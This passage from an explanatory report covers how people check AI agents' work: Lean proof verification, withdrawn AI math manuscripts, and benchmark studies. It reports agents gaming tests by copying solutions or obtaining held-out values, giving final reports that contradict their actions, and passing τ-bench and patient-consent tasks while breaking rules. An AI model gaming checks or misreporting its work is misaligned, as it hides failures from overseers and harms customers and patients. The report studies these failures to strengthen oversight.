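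Agents can also pass a test without solving the problem. The Decoder notes that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' own histories. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classifies such "unearned" passes. They include runs in which an agent obtained held-out values it was supposed to derive, and runs whose final report contradicts the trajectory. The test result can't reveal either problem, so someone still has to read the trajectory.

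### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest external check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a form that a program called the kernel can check step by step against fixed rules. The kernel checks only the formal proof, so persuasive prose accompanying it can't affect the result.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports. (The Xena Project is a blog about Lean for mathematicians.)

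The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked code, but this is weak evidence that code prevented errors. There was only one error, and it had a 55% chance of occurring among the manuscripts without code even if code made no difference. A better reason to trust the Lean proofs is that a wrong sign would normally produce a step that doesn't follow, which the kernel would reject.

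Lean users can check a proof at four levels, which The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes:

1. The editor displays a double check mark when the kernel accepts the proof. The proof may still depend on an unfinished one elsewhere, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof.
2. A command lists every axiom (basic assumption) that the proof relies on. The list exposes missing proofs and any assumptions the author has added.
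3. A separate tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, in case some code added a theorem without having the kernel check it.
4. Someone other than the proof's author writes out the theorem in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it, and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem.

The fourth level is for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Even this level relies on the kernel having no bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a fix for a kernel bug that a malicious program could use to get a false theorem accepted.

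If a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement is guaranteed to follow from its definitions and Lean's axioms. People must still confirm that the statement means what the author intended. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

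That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If an author accidentally required n to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof of the theorem.

Lean code can also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls the corollary an impressive result in itself and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

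Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but can still be a large job. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. In November 2026, Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the group definitions carefully.

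Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. A mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. A proof would be less reassuring about mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, applied Lean to ordinary logic questions. Their method translates the facts into formal premises and the question into a statement, P. A model then tries to prove P and to disprove it, and Lean checks both attempts. For the kettle, the premises would be that it arrived 12 days ago and that customers qualify within 30 days, and P would be that this customer qualifies.

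Lean would accept that proof even if the 30 days came from last year's policy page, because a proof checker tests validity and takes the premises as given. The system also has no formal check for the answer "unknown". Lean can check a proof of P or of its opposite, but the claim that the facts settle neither rests on the model's own reasoning.

### Correct outcomes that break the rules

A state check can be accurate and still miss how the agent reached that state. Cao and colleagues examined runs by three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that scores the outcome. GPT-5 judged the runs with access to the company's policy, the expected result and the full transcript. It looked for six problems: breaking the policy, misstating it, misreporting data, claiming an action the agent hadn't taken, ignoring the customer's wishes, and leaving a question unanswered.

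| Agent and domain | Runs that passed | Runs that passed without a violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A company choosing between the last two models by retail pass rate would pick Mistral, although Kimi completed more of the work properly.

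The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms explain little of the result. They reviewed only flagged runs by hand, so the true rates could be higher. Some passes were accidents. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out, but the benchmark still recorded a success.

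The rates don't measure how much harm the violations did. A misstated rule counts as much as a forbidden refund, and misstated rules made up 26% to 48% of the airline violations, depending on the model. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score. But in the larger set of Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were of a single rule, which forbade the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and few customers would care if the agent did that.

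The violations in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, are more serious. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those successful runs (28%). Across all the runs, 82% of the incidents involving permissions were about consent. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on easy cases to 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones, so a correct outcome was weaker evidence of proper conduct on harder cases.

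To find such violations, an overseer has to check the trajectory rather than the agent's account of what it did. If the system logs every tool call, a program can check whether a record of consent came before the first disclosure, without relying on what the agent wrote. Mohammadi's eight fixed rules caught most of the planted faults in a similar way.

### Wrong answer keys and work without a check

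When an agent's answer doesn't match the reference answer, the reference may be wrong, so overseers have reason to check it before treating the mismatch as the agent's mistake. Nwadike and colleagues cite several audits that found ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers in well-known benchmarks, and correcting them sometimes changed which model ranked first. Yeadon and colleagues found the same problem in their physics questions, and a wrong reference answer can also mislead an AI judge.

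Some requirements have no reliable automatic check. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks that their programs couldn't fully verify and left them out of the benchmark. In a drawing program, for instance, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not detect whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes.

Seventeen in 1,000 would be a poor estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers had already limited their tasks to ones whose outcomes a program could inspect. A company that asks an agent for a market analysis or a tactful letter can check the figures and the address against a database, but not the tact. A person has to judge that, perhaps with the help of arguments for and against the result.

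### Cost, and which claims to check first

Checking by hand is slow. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours working out why projects had turned down 326 fixes by AI agents, or about 18 minutes each. At that rate, one person could not review 100 changes in a day, because the work would take about 30 hours.

Automatic checks usually take little computing power to run, but someone has to build and debug them first. Some also need a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

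AI is also making checks easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes that AI has made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean, and he links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Wei and colleagues relied on AI to write their checking programs, but the 76 faults they found are a reason to test such programs before trusting them.

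When an overseer can't check every claim, a rough estimate of each check's value helps with the choice:

value of a check = P(claim is false) × P(check catches it) × loss avoided − cost of the check

The table applies this to the refund agent, using invented figures. The loss for the policy check is based on an outdated limit leading to 50 wrong refunds of $60 each before anyone notices.

| Claim | Chance it is false | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Cost | Value |
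|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days is less than 30 | 0.01% | 100% | $60 | $0.01 | about $0 |
| The refund went through | 5% | 95% | $100 | $0.10 | $4.65 |
| The agent explained the policy correctly | 10% | 80% | $5 | $2 | −$1.60 |
| The 30-day limit is still in force (one check for the whole day) | 1% | 100% | $3,000 | $2 | $28 |

The arithmetic is the easiest claim to check by reading the trajectory, but checking it is worth almost nothing. Checking the policy limit is worth the most because every refund that day depends on it. Checking the explanation isn't worth two dollars of a person's time here, but it would be if a misstatement could expose the company to a lawsuit.

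The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms, which may be large if each one delays a customer's refund. It also applies only if the overseer can still prevent or recover the loss. If nobody can reverse a payment or restore a deleted file, the check has to come before the action.

An overseer who checks only the claims that seem most likely to be false will miss unexpected kinds of failure. A developer who trains an agent against the same checks may also teach it to pass them without doing the work, as happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It therefore makes sense to check some runs at random. If 300 random runs all pass an accurate check, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ 300.

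Random checks also find failures regardless of how coherent the trajectories seem, so a company can use them to measure how often its agent's failed runs are coherent. A good agent requires many checks because it rarely fails. If 5% of its runs fail, the company would have to check about 2,000 runs to collect 100 failures.
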